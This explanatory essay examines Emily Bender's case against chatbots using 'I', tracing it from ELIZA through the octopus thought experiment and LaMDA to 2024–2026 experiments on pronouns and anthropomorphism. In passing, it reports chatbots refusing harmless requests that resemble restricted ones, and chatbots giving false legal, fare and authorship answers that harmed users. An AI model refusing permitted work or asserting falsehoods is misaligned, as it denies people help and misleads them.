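# Emily Bender's case against chatbots that say "I"

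## Where the argument comes from, 1966 to 2022

Emily M. Bender is a linguist at the University of Washington who studies how computers process language. She argues that chatbots should not call themselves "I", because the word leads people to imagine a mind where, in her view, there is none. She also objects to how people talk about chatbots, for instance when a researcher writes that a program "understands" a question, but this is a separate complaint, and evidence about one does not settle the other.

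Both complaints rest on an account of how people make sense of language. The puzzle it has to explain goes back to a 1960s program named ELIZA.

### ELIZA

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote ELIZA for research on conversation between people and machines. A user typed a sentence on a typewriter connected to the computer, and the program typed a sentence back. *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) describes how the program scans the user's sentence for a keyword, splits the sentence according to a template for that keyword, and reassembles some of the pieces around a stock phrase.

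The script that made ELIZA famous imitates a psychotherapist. Weizenbaum explains that the program swaps first-person and second-person pronouns as it scans the user's input, whatever the context. If a user types "You are very helpful", the swap gives "I are very helpful". A rule for "I are" then prints "What makes you think I am" followed by the rest of the sentence. The reply is "What makes you think I am very helpful", in which "I" comes from the user's "you".

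Other rules discard most of the sentence. If the user types "I know everybody laughed at me", the keyword "everybody" outranks the keyword "I", and the program can print "Who in particular are you thinking of". When the program finds no keyword in the input, it prints one of four stock lines that Weizenbaum wrote in advance, such as "I am not sure I understand you fully".

Weizenbaum had his program play a therapist because a therapist can keep a conversation going while knowing almost nothing. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist answers "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the psychiatrist has some purpose in asking. He pointed out that this assumption comes from the patient, as does the belief that the psychiatrist has background knowledge, insight and the ability to reason. He wrote that people will make excuses for an odd reply, but if they make too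 many and the excuses contradict each other, their whole image of the other speaker may collapse.

Weizenbaum opened his paper with the hope that explaining ELIZA would break the illusion, but some of his subjects were already very hard to convince that it was not human. In the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) retells two later episodes that shocked Weizenbaum. His secretary asked him to leave the room so he would not see her private exchanges with the program, and professional psychologists talked excitedly about using it to widen access to therapy. People's tendency to credit a program with understanding because it outputs fluent language is now called the ELIZA effect. Bender adds, in a single clause, that first-person pronouns strengthen the illusion.

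The ELIZA stories are weak evidence. They are anecdotes about a handful of people, and Weizenbaum reported no comparison with a script that avoided "I". They do show that a very crude program can produce the effect, but not which feature of the program produces it.

### From words to a speaker's mind

Bender's explanation begins with how people communicate with each other. Drawing on work in psycholinguistics and pragmatics, she thinks this involves much more than an author packing a meaning into words and a reader unpacking it, as many people assume.

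Bender and Alexander Koller, a computational linguist at Saarland University, spell out the alternative in their 2020 paper on natural language understanding (NLU), *Climbing towards NLU*. They distinguish an expression's conventional meaning, which stays constant across all its uses, from a speaker's communicative intent, which is what the speaker is trying to get across by choosing those words in that situation. They define meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) in which e is an expression and i is an intent that people can use e to evoke, and understanding as getting from e to i.

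Listeners need more than conventional meaning to understand a speaker. One of their examples is a photographer who asks somebody to "do a Napoleon" for the camera. The listener can't work out what to do just from knowing that Napoleon was a French emperor. They have to consider the camera and what this photographer could want, and so they pose with one hand inside their coat. Readers similarly work out what a writer meant by considering what the writer knew and what the writer expected readers to know. Making sense of a text therefore involves imagining the mind of whoever produced it. People do this automatically, and it works well with human authors, even when readers guess wrong about an author's beliefs.

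In the lecture *Meaning making with artificial interlocutors and risks of language technology*, Bender (2024) first uses a sign reading "Dogs must be carried" in a joke about ambiguity. One character picks up a dog, and another complains that nobody mentioned having to bring one. The words allow either reading, and readers rule out the silly one by guessing what the people who put up the sign meant. Bender later says that the sign has no communicative intent because it is "just a piece of metal", but that it represents the intent of some person or group.

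She then applies the question to machines, and her answers are a matter of degree. A calculator probably works like the sign, representing its makers' intent to give correct answers. A flight-booking program has a narrow intent of its own, such as eliciting the details its database needs. For ELIZA, the best candidate she can find is an intent to output engaging, on-topic text, which she considers "tenuous" and too remote from what the sentences conventionally mean. Bender therefore accepts that a machine's output can carry an intent, provided that the intent connects to the particular words on the screen.

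The lecture also introduces public commitment, which is what a speaker is on record as having said and can be held to. In her example, A wonders aloud whether to take an umbrella and asks B if it is raining. B says yes. A concludes that B thinks A should take the umbrella, and B protests, "I didn't say that." B is on record as claiming that it is raining and cannot disown that claim. If it is dry outside, B was either lying or misinformed. But B can disown the advice about the umbrella, because A worked that out by further reasoning.

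When a person says "I," the word identifies who will have to answer for what follows. A chatbot's "I" has the same grammar but identifies no such person. A company may still have to answer for the text. Bender's slides include the case of Air Canada, which in February 2024 had to honor a bereavement-fare policy that a chatbot had output. Her point is that an organization would hardly want to be accountable for specific content it can't control.

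### The octopus

The account so far explains why people would imagine a mind behind machine text. To show that they are mistaken, Bender also needs a claim about the machine, which she and Koller made in 2020 with a thought experiment.

Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A hyperintelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at spotting statistical patterns. It eventually learns to predict how B will answer A. One day O cuts the cable and answers in B's place.

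Small talk goes well, since O's replies only have to be coherent. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks. O doesn't know what a coconut or a rope is, but it has a record of B's replies to similar messages and sends "Cool idea, great job!" A may well accept this. Finally, a bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks for help building a weapon. Bender and Koller argue that O fails here, because the task requires linking words to things. They tried the question on GPT-2, a language model of the time (a program that learns from large amounts of text to output likely next words). It continued, "You're not going to get away with this!"

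O stands for any system that learns only from form, the observable side of language, such as marks on a page. Such a system sees expressions (e) without the communicative intents (i) behind them, so it has no way to learn the pairing of the two, which is how Bender and Koller define meaning. The essay *To Dissect an Octopus* traces the dispute to a 2018 Twitter argument and notes that Bender and Koller's paper won a thematic award at the Association for Computational Linguistics' 2020 conference.

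The most serious objection is to the definition of meaning. Christopher Manning, a computational linguist at Stanford, told Weil (2023), in the magazine profile *You Are Not a Parrot*, that tying meaning to things in the world is a narrow, twentieth-century position. In his broader view, describing the contexts in which people use a word gives its meaning. If he is right, an octopus that has followed enough conversations has learned a good deal of meaning, because it has learned the contexts in which people use words.

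Bender and Koller answered in the paper that philosophers who tie meaning to use have in mind people using language to convey intents to other people, and that the pattern of words in a body of text is only a trace of that use. They argued that more text would not help, because people keep forming new intents about a changing world, and O would have to memorize infinitely many pairs of message and reply. They also noted that Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it, and that infants in an English-speaking setting picked up Mandarin sound distinctions from a live speaker but not from recordings. Bender pressed the same point in a debate with Manning at a conference in July 2022, saying that language takes at least two people working together with joint attention. Manning thought that what faces and gestures add is "marginal".

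The reply's weak point is the word "memorize". A system that generalizes does not need a stored answer for every message, and the thought experiment itself allows that O may generalize across similar words. The evidence from children shows how humans learn, but it is weak evidence of what a very different learner can extract from far more text. The bear example is also out of date, since current chatbots give sensible answers to questions like A's.

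Bender and Koller's 2020 argument covers only systems that learn from form alone. They grant that photographs, labeled examples or even the test cases in computer code could supply some meaning. Companies now train chatbots on people's ratings of their output as well as on plain text, so the argument, read strictly, applies less to these chatbots, and their success does not refute it. Bender does not accept that limit and maintains in her 2026 article that today's chatbots still manipulate only linguistic form.

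For the case against "I", the catapult example matters more than the bear example. A reads "Cool idea, great job!" as praise from a friend because A does all the interpreting, and would do so however much O understood. This part of the argument holds even if Manning is right about meaning. The further claim that A is wholly deceived would not hold, because A's mistake shrinks the more O understands.

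### The bright line

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, which Bender published in March 2021 with Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major, Margaret Mitchell and others, made her widely known. Gebru and Mitchell had led Google's Ethical AI team. According to Weil, Google told its employees to take their names off the paper, and both women lost their jobs, which they regard as retaliation.

"Stochastic parrot" is a derogatory term for a language model, defined as a system that "haphazardly" strings together linguistic forms according to how they tend to combine, "without any reference to meaning". The word "haphazardly" now looks wrong. The encyclopedia article *Stochastic parrot* cites research on the inner workings of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku that found "internally generated plans for its future outputs". Planning its words makes the model much less like a parrot, though a plan is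 still not a communicative intent in Bender's sense, since it need not involve wanting to tell anyone anything.

Bender, Gebru and colleagues also raise a concern about readers that does not depend on that description. They argue that people take text in their own language to express the intent of someone accountable for it, and that synthetic text can enter a conversation with nobody accountable. They cite the case of a Palestinian man who posted "good morning" in Arabic on Facebook. Software translated the post into fluent Hebrew as "attack them", and Israeli police arrested him after readers took the translation for what he meant.

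"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" extends its argument in the conclusion to programs that imitate people. It says that applications that "aim to believably mimic humans" bring a risk of extreme harms, and that "synthetic human behavior is a bright line in ethical AI development". The rest of that sentence calls for developers to understand and model the effects on society in order to block foreseeable harm, which is milder than the prohibition "bright line" suggests. The paper also calls for research on the benefits of mimicry as well as its risks, but it offers no experiment on how mimicry affects the people who talk to such programs. The 2021 warning concerned imitation in general, of which saying "I" is one small part.

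### LaMDA

A real case came fifteen months later, in June 2022, again at Google. Blake Lemoine, an engineer in the company's Responsible AI group, said publicly that he believed LaMDA, a research system for generating chatbots, was sentient. Axios' *Chatbot AI has a mind of its own, Google engineer claims* (2022) reported that his chats with the system had persuaded him, that Google disagreed, and that it had put him on paid leave. Google fired him that summer.

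*Is LaMDA Sentient?* (Lemoine, 2022) presents the conversation, which Lemoine spliced together from several sessions, editing some of the human prompts but none of LaMDA's output. *Fantasy Fears and Real Issues* (Malik, 2022), a newspaper column, opens with the most widely repeated line, "I want everyone to understand that I am, in fact, a person." But the transcript begins with another first-person sentence, which describes LaMDA as a "friendly and always helpful automatic language model". At least in Google's view and Bender's, that description is true and the claim to be a person is false, though both use "I". Near the start, Lemoine also asked whether LaMDA would like to work on a project with him, a question that already treats the program as having wishes. One transcript therefore cannot separate the effect of the word "I" from the effect of the user's own assumptions.

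Bender wrote about the case that month in the Guardian, under the headline "Human-like programs abuse our empathy – even Google engineers aren't immune". She repeated the explanation she had been giving since her octopus thought experiment. LaMDA predicts likely sequences of words, which become meaningful when people read them, and readers of fluent text reflexively imagine a mind that produced it. Lemoine did this despite being an engineer, as ELIZA's users had despite Weizenbaum's explanations. Bender put most of the blame on systems whose design invites the mistake, and she asked companies to disclose what they train such a system to do, what data they use, and who chose the data and why.

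## Bender's objection to "I", 2022 to 2026

In her Guardian article on LaMDA, *Human-like programs abuse our empathy*, Bender (2022) wrote that Google was "decidedly leaning in" to designs that persuade people they have met an independent intelligence. Over the next four years she singled out one element of such designs, the word "I", and called it a choice that companies make. Whether companies choose it depends on how the word gets into a chatbot's output.

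### How a chatbot comes to output "I"

ELIZA's "I" is easy to trace because Weizenbaum wrote the rules that produced it. A modern chatbot's "I" doesn't come from handwritten rules. A company first trains a language model on a huge amount of text, much of it in the first person, such as forum posts, letters, novels and interviews. After "How was your trip?", a likely next word is "I". At this stage, "I" refers to whoever is speaking in the text, so if the input is the opening of a sea captain's letter, it refers to the captain.

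Companies then narrow this crowd of speakers to one persona, a consistent character with apparent opinions. They typically train the model further on sample conversations in which an assistant gives helpful answers, and then on people's ratings of its output, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. They also start each conversation with hidden instructions, called a system prompt, that can set a name, a tone and topics to avoid.

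The sentence "I am a language model" reflects both stages. Its grammar comes from human writing, but the self-description comes from the company's training, since hardly anyone had written that sentence about themselves before chatbots existed. *AnthroScore* (2024), a paper on measuring anthropomorphism in text, counts variants of the sentence, which ChatGPT often outputs, as anthropomorphic because they assign personhood to the program.

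Bender is therefore about half right to call "I" a design choice. A model learns to use the word from its training text, but a company can train it to avoid the word, just as it trains for politeness. Banning "I" everywhere would break ordinary tasks, such as writing a user's cover letter. Bender's objection makes sense only for the "I" that refers to the chatbot, which companies kept and built a character around.

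### Her statements

In December 2022, two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Bender and Chirag Shah, a colleague at her university, published the essay *All-knowing machines are a fantasy*. Mind Matters (2022) quotes their list of what such systems lack: understanding, communicative intent, a model of the world, and "any ability to be accountable for the truth" of their output. Bender's case against "I" later drew on both the lack of mental qualities and the lack of accountability.

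Bender's bluntest statement appeared in the Spanish newspaper El País on 18 March 2023. The headline, listed with her interviews on her *Media* page, quotes her and translates as "Chatbots shouldn't speak in the first person. It's a problem that they seem human."

She explained her objection more fully in December 2024 on The Pulse, a science podcast. WHYY's *Artificial voices sound like us, but they lack fundamental qualities*, which prints parts of the interview, quotes her as saying there is "absolutely no reason" for a chatbot to use the pronoun, "because there's no 'I' in there". She then describes the designers' reason, which she considers misguided. They want technology to be frictionless, and people already know how to talk to each other, so a computer that people can talk to looks easy to use. Bender replies that this makes it hard to understand what the system can do and what people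 should use it for. "No reason" is best read as "no good reason", and people can still disagree about whether the ease is worth the confusion.

Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna describe the same illusion in the first chapter of *The AI Con* (2025), but they attribute it to fluent text, not to pronouns. They write that people find it hard not to imagine "some humanlike mind" behind language that reflects nobody's thoughts. They add that the label "AI" makes the problem worse, because it lumps chatbots together with unrelated tools such as photo-sharpening software and makes each seem cleverer.

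Bender returned to the subject in January 2026 in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, an opinion article written with Nanna Inie of the IT University of Copenhagen. They list "I" and "me", along with the chat interface itself, as design choices that create the illusion of a conversation partner. They add that the text is something that "actually no one is accountable for".

Air Canada's chatbot case shows that this last claim is too strong. In an encyclopedia article published that June, Bender makes a better version of it, writing that when an organization automates a decision, accountability becomes harder to trace "though no less present". She takes four causes from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum: many people contribute to a system, software licenses deny liability, everyone accepts bugs as normal, and people blame the computer because it is the nearest cause. Nissenbaum's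 list concerns software in general, but "I" plausibly encourages people to blame the computer, because a program that outputs "I made a mistake" appears to take the blame.

### The argument in steps

Most of these remarks are a sentence or two long, and Bender makes them while discussing something larger. Combined with her account of how people read, they amount to this argument:

1. People make sense of text by imagining the mind of whoever produced it.
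2. A chatbot has no mind behind its text.
3. A chatbot's use of "I" strengthens the impression that it has one.
4. That impression hides what the system can do and who answers for its output.

Therefore, chatbots should not call themselves "I".

Bender's conclusion depends on the claim that "I" strengthens the impression of a mind, but her own theory makes that claim harder to defend. If people reflexively imagine a mind behind any fluent text, they may do so just as readily without the pronoun. Experiments would have to measure how much "I" adds. If it adds nothing, her argument still counts against fluent chatbots in general but gives no reason to object to "I" in particular.

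The account of reading is less essential to the case against "I". It explains why the word can mislead even people who know how a program works, but the case would be just as strong if the word misled people in some other way.

The conclusion holds only if imagining a mind behind a chatbot does some harm, since readers of novels imagine minds all the time without being harmed. Bender and Hanna's book describes a case in which a wrong idea about a chatbot hurt people. In May 2023 Jared Mumm, a professor at Texas A&M University, suspected his students of using ChatGPT to write their final essays. He put the essays into ChatGPT and asked whether it had written them. The output was yes, so he gave the whole class incomplete grades, and the university temporarily denied some seniors their diplomas. A person could have answered his question from memory, but ChatGPT had no record of other users'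 conversations to check and could only output a plausible reply. The case is weak evidence against chatbots saying "I", though, because Mumm must have misunderstood how ChatGPT worked before he typed the question.

In *Beyond the Hype*, a summary of their book, Bender and Hanna state without qualification that chatbots have no mind. Bender told WHYY that a language model has access to "a shadow" of conventional meaning, because words with similar meanings turn up in similar contexts, but no access to communicative intent. Some AI leaders answer that people are no different. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, tweeted in 2022, "I am a stochastic parrot and so r u". Bender replies that people reuse each other's phrases because the phrases mean something to them, and in her 2024 lecture she calls the comparison "inherently dehumanizing". Her reply describes people fairly, but it doesn't establish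 what happens inside a trained network, and the comparison could be true even if it is dehumanizing.

If a chatbot does have some kind of mind, the reason Bender gave WHYY fails, because there is an "I" in there. Much of the rest of her case still holds. A user who imagines a humanlike mind could still be badly wrong about what the chatbot remembers, or fail to realize that the same "I" is talking to a million other people. And only Air Canada could pay the refund, whatever went on inside its chatbot.

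If the question is open, using "I" suggests one answer and banning it suggests the opposite, and nobody can vouch for either. Uncertainty is a good reason to tell users plainly what the system is and who runs it, but a weaker reason to ban the word.

### Rewriting a refusal

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, proposed that chatbots name the company instead of saying "I". FlowingData (2025), quoting a New York Times article by Kashmir Hill, reports that he first noticed ChatGPT's use of the first person in 2023, in a refusal that began "My apologies". In *The Simple Change Tech Bros Refuse to Make*, the essayist Jeannette Cooperman (2026) suggests removing the speaker altogether, with replies such as "Not an answerable question here" that make the problem the subject. The table applies both ideas to the same refusal, with Shneiderman's wording slightly shortened.

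| Version | Wording | What the user learns |
|---|---|---|
| First person | "My apologies, but I won't be able to help you with that request." | Somebody is sorry and cannot help. |
| No speaker | "No answer available here for this request." | No answer is coming. |
| Company named | "OpenAI designed GPT-4 not to respond to requests like this one." | A company made a rule, and the user can complain to it. |

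The first-person version misleads even a reader who knows that no one is sorry, because "won't be able to" presents a company's policy as an inability. The version with no speaker removes the regret but still hides the policy, and users might even conclude that their question has no answer. Removing the pronoun also doesn't always remove the speaker. Another of Cooperman's suggestions, "Could you please rephrase that", has no "I" but still sounds like a request from someone.

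Shneiderman writes in *On AI Anthropomorphism* that his version "would clarify responsibility". It does when OpenAI intended the refusal. But a model trained to output refusals for some requests also outputs them for harmless requests that look similar, and then "OpenAI designed" is wrong because OpenAI never intended those refusals. "OpenAI's GPT-4 did not answer this request", followed by a link to the company's rules, would be safer.

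The example also shows that naming the company and removing "I" are separate improvements, though Bender's argument treats them as one. Users can tell whom to blame from "OpenAI trained me not to help with this", even though it keeps a first-person pronoun, but not from the version with no speaker. Her concern about accountability is therefore a better argument for naming the company than for removing "I".

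### Replacing the conversation

Bender often wants to go further and remove the conversation too. In her 2024 lecture, she warns that people tend to believe a system that converses well, although the conversation gives them little idea of what the system is good for. She advises anyone considering a conversational interface that "sometimes (often?) the answer is: don't". *Beyond Anthropomorphism* (Cheng and Murthy, 2026) likewise attributes much of the anthropomorphism around language models to interface design, and sets out a spectrum of other metaphors that designers could use.

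Bender's example is a chatbot that New York City set up in October 2023 to answer legal questions, which gave out false information. She argues that the city needed a search interface to its roughly 2,000 web pages, but got a chatbot that "made stuff up while pointing to them". Search would have provided the public commitment that the chatbot lacked, because a search result leads to a page that the city wrote and can be held to.

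Another example from the lecture shows that search can mislead people even without a chatbot persona. In March 2020 Bender was helping an older relative with a medical question and searched for "urgent care nurse line". Google displayed a snippet from a page about a service for enrolled patients only, but the snippet left out that restriction, and she wasted time on hold with the wrong service. In her analysis, the page's owners were committed to the text in its full context, and Google was committed to the claim that the snippet answered her question.

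In both cases the harm came from what the system left out or made up. New York's chatbot would have given the same false legal information without the word "I". The case for search is stronger than the case against the pronoun, because search at least shows users the original page, which they can check.

### How people should describe chatbots

Even if a company removed "I" from its chatbot, journalists could still write that the chatbot "thinks". Bender's proposals about such wording derive from a 1976 complaint by the computer scientist Drew McDermott about "wishful mnemonics". McDermott wrote that a programmer who names the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND may mislead a lot of people, most of all himself. He said the programmer should instead call it G0034 and see if he can still convince anyone that it understands something.

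Inie, Zukerman and Bender took up the phrase in *De-anthropomorphizing "AI"*, a 2026 paper in the journal First Monday. They sorted the humanizing language they found in scientific texts, news articles and company blog posts into eight categories, as Glessmer (2026) explains in the blog post *Currently reading Inie et al. (2026)*. In June 2026 Bender and Inie turned the categories into a guide for general readers, *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*. The table gives an example of each category, drawn from the guide and from Glessmer's summary.

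| Category | Usual wording | Suggested replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cognizer | artificial intelligence | probabilistic automation |
| Products of cognition | the model shows bias | the model reflects bias |
| Emotion | ChatGPT struggles to do something | none, since computers have no emotions to describe |
| Communication | prompt; answer | text input; output |
| Agent | ChatGPT assisted students | the students used ChatGPT |
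| Human role analogy | tutor; co-creator | a description of what the tool does |
| Names and pronouns | who's right? | is the machine output correct? |
| Biological metaphors | the model consumes data | data is used in setting model weights |

The term "probabilistic automation" is older than the guide. *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (2024) pairs humanizing descriptions of products with plainer ones. In one description, Judy, a program for court juries, has a "brain" whose "digital neurons digest" trial transcripts, while in the plainer version it has a CPU whose algorithms process them. On a podcast that GeekWire covered in May 2025, Bender objected that the usual term, "artificial intelligence", makes a tool for transcribing recordings sound as if it might do much more.

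The replacements for agent words are the most useful, because they put people back into the sentence. Brookings, a Washington think tank, similarly argued in May 2026 that saying a system "decided" something makes responsibility look less clear than saying a company configured, tested and deployed the system. By that standard, "data is used in setting model weights" is a poor replacement, because it leaves out the people who collected the data and trained the model.

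Other suggestions lose information or add an opinion. The usual term for a confident falsehood in a chatbot's output is "hallucination". Bender and Inie replace it with "undesirable output", which could equally describe a rude joke. For "AI agent" they offer "probabilistic, unverified software manipulator", partly because they like its "suitably gross" acronym. The phrase is good mockery, but it would be inaccurate for any system that somebody had verified.

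The vocabulary also depends more on the claim that chatbots have no minds than the case against "I" does. "The students used ChatGPT" is true whether or not ChatGPT has a mind, but a rule against writing that a model "reasons" improves accuracy only if the model doesn't reason. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) includes more cautious advice from the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who suggests replacing "the AI system knows the answer" with "the AI system's output contains that answer". The replacement is accurate whether or not the system has a mind.

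The category of names and pronouns comes closest to the dispute over "I", but it covers the words that people use for chatbots, such as "who". Companies choose their chatbots' names, and Bender and Inie complain that once Anthropic has called its chatbot Claude, everyone else has to repeat a person's name or use a phrase like "Anthropic's conversation simulator". Glessmer notices that the paper's list of humanizing pronouns omits "it" and wonders whether that word should be included. She also mentions that children on her bus talk to "chattis", a local nickname for ChatGPT, so users can supply a pet name even when the company has chosen a technical one.

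Bender and Inie connect the two disputes in their January article. They describe changing the way people talk about chatbots as "swimming upstream", partly because the products output "I" and "me". Someone who reads "I think" on a screen all day could plausibly start writing that the chatbot thinks, but they offer no measurement of that effect.

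## What experiments have found, 2021 to 2026

Researchers can test whether people imagine a mind behind a chatbot's text, and whether the word "I" makes them do it more. They can also measure some of the harm Bender fears, such as misplaced trust. Her claim about "I" is the hardest of these to test, because chatbots usually use the word along with apologies, opinions and a friendly tone.

### Varying the pronoun

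In an early attempt, *Chatbots language design* (2021), Chaves, Egbert and colleagues took answers that human tourist assistants had given about Flagstaff, Arizona, and rewrote them in the style of dialogues for language learners. They added first-person pronouns, changing "There are 50 miles of trails" to "We have 50 miles of trails", and also changed the number of nouns, contractions and many other features. They told 178 people online that the answers came from a chatbot, and asked them to choose between the two versions for appropriateness, credibility and overall experience.

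Participants mostly preferred the original answers. The researchers then used a statistical model to estimate how each feature affected the 4,718 choices, and concluded that people favored answers with more first-person pronouns. But they had counted "I" and "we" together, and they suspected that "we" explained the preference, because "I" often appeared in phrases such as "I'd suggest", and people seemed to avoid answers containing "would".

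Even the direction of this result is doubtful. Chaves and colleagues define each feature's value as its count in the original answer minus its count in the rewritten one, so the value is negative when the rewrite adds pronouns. First-person pronouns had a positive weight in the model, so adding them lowers the odds that someone picks the rewritten answer. Taken literally, the definitions mean that people preferred fewer first-person pronouns, the opposite of what the paper concluded.

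Twelve more people took the test in a lab and explained their choices. One disliked "I" because it seemed like a developer's trick to make the bot appear to have opinions, and said it "sounds too much like pandering". Another found "We have 50 miles of trails" more personable than the version without a pronoun. Unlike "I", "we" at least suggests that an organization, such as a visitor center, is behind the answer. Each of these remarks came from one person, and the researchers excluded the lab answers from their statistics.

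Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2024), in *Believing Anthropomorphism*, isolated the effect of the pronoun much better. The team, most of whom worked at Google, had 2,165 American adults put 20 fixed questions to a simulated chatbot about medications, health, careers, travel and cooking. Everyone got the same prewritten answers, except that each answer began "Here's what I found" for half the participants and "Here's what the system found" for the other half. Half of each group also heard a computer-generated female voice read the answers aloud.

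Participants rated each answer as they went along. At the end, they rated the whole system's trustworthiness and scored it on five scales, such as artificial to real. The five scales together gave an anthropomorphism score out of 25.

| What participants rated | Effect of "I" | Effect of adding a voice |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropomorphism | none found | higher |
| Overall trustworthiness | none found | none found |
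| Accuracy of the answers | higher for medications, lower for careers | higher overall |
| Risk if an answer were wrong | lower for medications, higher for careers | none found |
| Whether they would check another source | more likely for travel, but only with a voice | none found overall |

The voice raised the anthropomorphism score by less than one point out of 25, and the experiment still clearly detected the increase. If "I" had made as much difference, the experiment would almost certainly have detected that too.

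The medication result is the most worrying for anyone who wants to keep "I", because a wrong answer about a dose can hurt someone. Cohn and colleagues speculate that "I" made the system sound like an expert on medication but made its career advice sound like mere opinion. They recommend that designers consider alternatives to "I", although participants who saw it were no less likely to say they would check the medication answers elsewhere.

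Some summaries make the finding sound stronger than it was. The paper's own abstract mentions the greater trust in medication answers but not the lower trust in career answers. *Humanizing Machines* (2025), a survey of research on anthropomorphic design, cites the experiment as evidence that "I" and emotive language make output seem more credible and less risky, without limiting the claim to medications. The 2026 review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* is more accurate. It reports no overall increase in anthropomorphism and "limited and sometimes opposing effects" on accuracy and risk.

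The experiment also has a serious weakness as a test of Bender's claim. It changed only the opening of each answer, and Cohn and colleagues admit that people may have stopped reading a phrase they saw 20 times. Real chatbots use "I" throughout a conversation, in phrases such as "I think" and "I'm sorry". Testing those phrases would be more realistic, but they add an opinion or an apology as well as a pronoun. Researchers would need to isolate the pronoun, for instance by comparing "I'm sorry" with "Sorry".

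Two years later, *Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models* (Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed data from 1,485 of the same participants. The youngest, aged 18 to 26, found the system less humanlike and less trustworthy than older people did. The voice had a similar effect at every age. An earlier abstract of this analysis, *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models* (Cohn, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), reported no overall effect of "I". Because the data are the same, this is not an independent confirmation.

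The 2026 paper also describes an older experiment that seems to support Bender's case. Young adults talked to one of two customer-service chatbots. One used words such as "I" and "me" and replied after a delay, while the other never referred to itself and replied at once. People found the first more humanlike and trusted it more, but either the pronouns or the delay could explain the difference.

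### Humanlike wording beyond "I"

The pronoun is only a small part of what can make a chatbot seem human. For *A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies* (2025), DeVrio, Cheng and colleagues collected 395 pieces of output from 50 sources, such as news articles and social media posts, where people had described a system as humanlike or harmful. They sorted the expressions they found into 19 types, including expressions of emotion, intention, morality and vulnerability. First-person pronouns fall under just one type, "self-awareness & identity", along with a chatbot's use of its own name.

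Most of the taxonomy's sample quotations contain "I", "me" or "my", since a claim to have feelings or memories usually needs a grammatical subject. But some very humanlike lines contain none of these words. Microsoft's Bing Chat produced "Why are you so stubborn?", and OpenAI's GPT-4 produced "Oh, for crying out loud." The taxonomy cannot show how often such lines occur or how much they affect people, because the researchers looked for striking cases and did not measure users' reactions.

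Telling users that they are talking to a machine doesn't necessarily help. Cheng, DeVrio and colleagues (2024), in *I Am the One and Only, Your Cyber BFF*, cite a chatbot reply that begins "For an AI like me, happiness is not the same". The reply discloses that the system is an AI but still suggests that it has an identity and can assess itself.

*Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025) counted humanlike behaviors in the output of four models from 2024, with another language model playing the user. First-person pronouns appeared far more often than other signs of personhood, so the researchers plotted them separately to keep them from hiding behaviors that might matter more. Apart from pronouns, GPT-4o's most frequent humanlike behavior was building a relationship with the user, followed by making claims about internal states. The counts measure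 how common "I" is but not how it affects people. Its effect could be large because it is repeated so often, or almost none because people stop noticing it.

*HumT DumT* (2025) scores the tone of a whole text by comparing how well the text fits a speaker people would call "he" or "she" with how well it fits one they would call "it". A text scores as more humanlike if it sounds like a particular individual and less so if it sounds like a general or abstract source. A chatty message without "I" could therefore score higher than a dry one that uses "I". Researchers could use such a measure to hold tone constant while varying the pronoun.

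Warmth is the most plausible rival explanation for the effect that Bender attributes to "I". In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) studied more than 2,000 interactions between people and language models. Warmth and cognitive empathy (grasping another person's point of view) predicted how humanlike people found a model, how much they trusted it and how close they felt to it. Competence predicted trust and closeness, but not how humanlike the model seemed. A chatbot that apologizes and sympathizes in the first person combines warmth with "I", so people can't tell from everyday use which one matters.

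One humanlike cue can also change the effect of another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* describes an experiment by Park and colleagues in which emotionally empathetic language made a system seem more humanlike when it was openly a chatbot, but not when it had a human name. "I" might likewise matter more in some chatbots than in others, and an experiment with one plain question-and-answer system would not show this.

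### Humanlike design in ten countries

The largest of these projects was *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025), two studies at Google Research with 3,500 participants in ten countries. In the first, 1,100 people held real conversations with GPT-4o in their own language for about four minutes, on everyday topics such as food. They knew it was a chatbot, and the researchers had instructed it not to claim to be human.

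Afterwards, 68% of participants rated the chatbot as somewhat or completely humanlike, and 75% rated it as conscious. This is good evidence for Bender's view that people readily credit fluent text with a mind, although the survey prompted them by asking about consciousness. When the researchers instead asked what had made the chatbot seem human or not, fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. More common answers were the flow of the conversation (32%), whether the chatbot understood their perspective (24%) and how fast it replied (23%).

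The second study tested whether design made a difference. The researchers assigned 2,400 people in six countries to one of four versions of the chatbot, which combined two sets of changes:

- **Appearance and delivery:** the more humanlike version had a name, such as Alex, and a human emoji, and used informal language and varied reply times. The other had a robot emoji and a steady, neutral delivery.
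- **Sociability:** the more humanlike version was warm and empathetic, asked follow-up questions and adapted to the user's style. The other stuck to facts and the task.

Each set of changes made the chatbot seem more humanlike by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale, and the two together by about 0.4. The changes did not significantly affect how conscious, intelligent or competent people thought it was. People sent more messages to the most humanlike version than to the least humanlike, a small effect of 0.25 standard deviations.

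Participants did not trust the more humanlike chatbots more overall. In a game with real rewards, they decided how many of 100 points to entrust to the chatbot. The average amounts for the most and least humanlike versions differed by only 0.002 standard deviations, and further tests ruled out all but a small effect. The effect may vary by country, since Brazilians reported more trust in some humanlike versions and Japanese participants reported less. But each country had only about 100 people per version, and the researchers call those comparisons exploratory.

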